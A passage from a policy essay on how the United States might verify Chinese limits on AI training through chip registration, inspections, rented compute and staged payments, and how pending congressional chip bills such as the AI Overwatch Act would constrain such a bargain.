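But Washington would learn little about China's total stock of chips from a full record of the ones it supplied. If it supplied 100,000 H200s and tracked every one, they would draw only about a tenth as much power as the restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis has counted in China, and China also has Huawei's chips. A developer could use the supplied chips for permitted work and do forbidden training on the others.

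Chips made in China would be the hardest to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that new chips can be tracked because production depends on so few suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML, but China is trying to build a supply chain without them. They would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. If that included the plants that make Huawei's chips, Beijing would have to open plants at the centre of its self-reliance programme to foreigners or close them.

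Washington should therefore make registering all advanced chips, whatever their origin, a condition of payment. Chinese owners would be reluctant to register smuggled ones. An amnesty might persuade them, and the United States would give up little, since the chips are already in China.

Rented compute is easier to monitor because the Chinese developer does not own the data centre. Auditors could check how much capacity the operator gives each customer, a method that Avellar and Grunewald rate as moderately effective but new. Nvidia said on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). But a developer could rent chips in Malaysia while training on unregistered ones at home, so inspectors would still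 need access to China.

Beijing has already reacted badly to the idea of tracking. In July 2025, less than three months after American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged back door in the H20. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, thinks China's stated security worries probably mattered less than protecting its chipmakers and holding out for better chips. Either way, American tracking gave the regulator a convenient reason to discourage purchases. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

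A location check is much less threatening than an off switch, since it can't stop a chip from working. But unless Chinese engineers could examine the software, they would have to take Nvidia's word that it does nothing else. Beijing might accept tracking more easily if both governments jointly tested the software and ran the servers, and if American developers' chips underwent the same checks. Under the Chip Security Act, the United States alone would decide on the tracking.

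Washington would also need enough people to follow up. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would solve this. They want private auditors to do much of the checking. A treaty would require China to accept those auditors too.

### Paying in stages

Washington can't recall delivered chips, so it has good reason to pay in small instalments, as the Multilateral Fund did. In the earlier example, a strict limit left China 40 worse off after it had counted the benefits of its own restraint and of American limits. Suppose those 40 are spread over four steps, and Washington pays 52 in instalments, each after inspectors have confirmed a step:

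| Step that China takes first | Cost to China | Instalment | China's loss if Washington doesn't pay | US loss if China takes the instalment and quits: delivered chips | The same with rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers its chips | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Lets inspectors count them | 10 | 12 | 7 | 20 | 12 |
| Shares test results for its latest models | 5 | 8 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| Keeps to the training cap for six months | 20 | 24 | 12 | 52 | 24 |

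China's loss is what it has given up so far minus what it has received. If Washington refused to pay after the inspections, China would have given up 15 and received 8, a loss of 7. The American figures assume that once China has quit, each unit of compute harms the United States as much as it helps China. They also assume, pessimistically, that the United States keeps no benefit from the earlier steps.

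Delivered chips accumulate, so the American loss from a breach grows with every instalment. With rented compute, Washington loses at most the instalment in progress. The figures for rented compute are upper limits, because Washington could end the rental as soon as it discovered a breach.

The last step is the most dangerous for both governments because it is the longest. They could split it into two quarters, in each of which China would lose 10 and then receive an instalment of 12. China's loss if Washington failed to deliver would fall from 12 to 2 after the first quarter and to nothing after the second, and the United States would risk 12 units of rented compute at a time instead of 24. Monthly instalments would reduce the risk further, but only if inspectors could finish their work within a month.

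The payments also can't have an agreed end while the cap continues, because once China had received its last chips, it would lose no further payment by breaking the cap. If the six-month step repeated indefinitely, China would gain 4 each time by staying. That might be enough to keep it in the bargain if the compute were rented, but with 52 units of chips already in its data centres, China might gain more by quitting and using them as it liked.

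In the table, American developers keep their own limits, which were worth 50 to China in the earlier example. If American labs secretly ignored those limits and Washington also withheld the last instalment, China's loss at the end would rise from 12 to 62. Beijing would therefore have more reason to inspect American labs than to worry about a late shipment. Chinese inspectors would want the same access to labs in California that American inspectors wanted to labs in Hangzhou, and American companies would worry just as much about their secrets. Amodei's plan for independent evaluators inside each company would help only if China trusted them.

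### How far China could rely on the United States

The chips or compute would probably come through export licences, which are easy to grant. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and it has changed its policy on chips for China several times since April 2025. Small instalments would limit Beijing's losses from one broken promise, but a Chinese company that builds a data centre around American chips needs supplies for years.

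A president could go further and sign an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's consent, but a later president could leave it just as easily. The Obama administration concluded the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 without making it a treaty, and President Trump withdrew in 2018. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Beijing could count on at most two years of the present policy, even if he never changed his mind. An executive agreement also can't permit a sale that a statute forbids.

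A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Congress can also override a treaty in American law by passing a later act. Few senators would vote for chip sales to China in any case.

A statute is harder to undo, because a president can't repeal it alone. But if it only allowed sales, officials could still refuse every licence. To give Beijing real security, Congress would have to require the Bureau to approve agreed quantities for as long as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping the limits. Even the 1985 nuclear agreement, which came closest to this, let Washington refuse any export.

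Congress has every right to take control of chip sales, since the president's authority over exports, as Khawam explains, comes mostly from laws that Congress passed. But the bills now before Congress would make a bargain harder. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that three of them would join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed them on 3 December. Faisal writes that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package.

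The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips or monitor inventories.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of Brookings expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because the president wants the military spending. If the ban on Blackwell sales became law this month, it would run until at least June 2028. Washington could not then offer its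 most attractive chips in the first half of 2027, when the offer might be worth most.

The 30-day review would give Congress little power to block chip exports. It is modeled on the rules for arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block a sale. None has succeeded, because the president can veto them. Lawmakers have more influence before the formal review starts, when the State Department generally waits for a senior committee member to lift an objection. A president who wanted to supply H200s every quarter might have to go through this process four times a year.

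Other clauses could do more damage. As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would cancel every existing licence to sell these chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". For each later licence, officials would have to certify that the sale wouldn't harm the American lead in installed computing power.

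An honest official would find it hard to sign that certification for a large transfer of chips. The bill also requires certifications about the Chinese military, American supply and national security, but none about limits that China has accepted in return. The final text may differ. If Congress wanted to leave room for a bargain, it could add an exception for sales under an agreement that inspectors can check.

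Without such a law, Beijing's best protection is its ability to retaliate. If Washington stopped supplying compute, China could stop admitting inspectors, let its developers exceed the cap and cut off gallium exports again. That threat gives the United States a reason to keep supplying compute even if no law requires it. But retaliation over a missed delivery could end the safety limits, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on how late a payment can be before the other side may stop complying.
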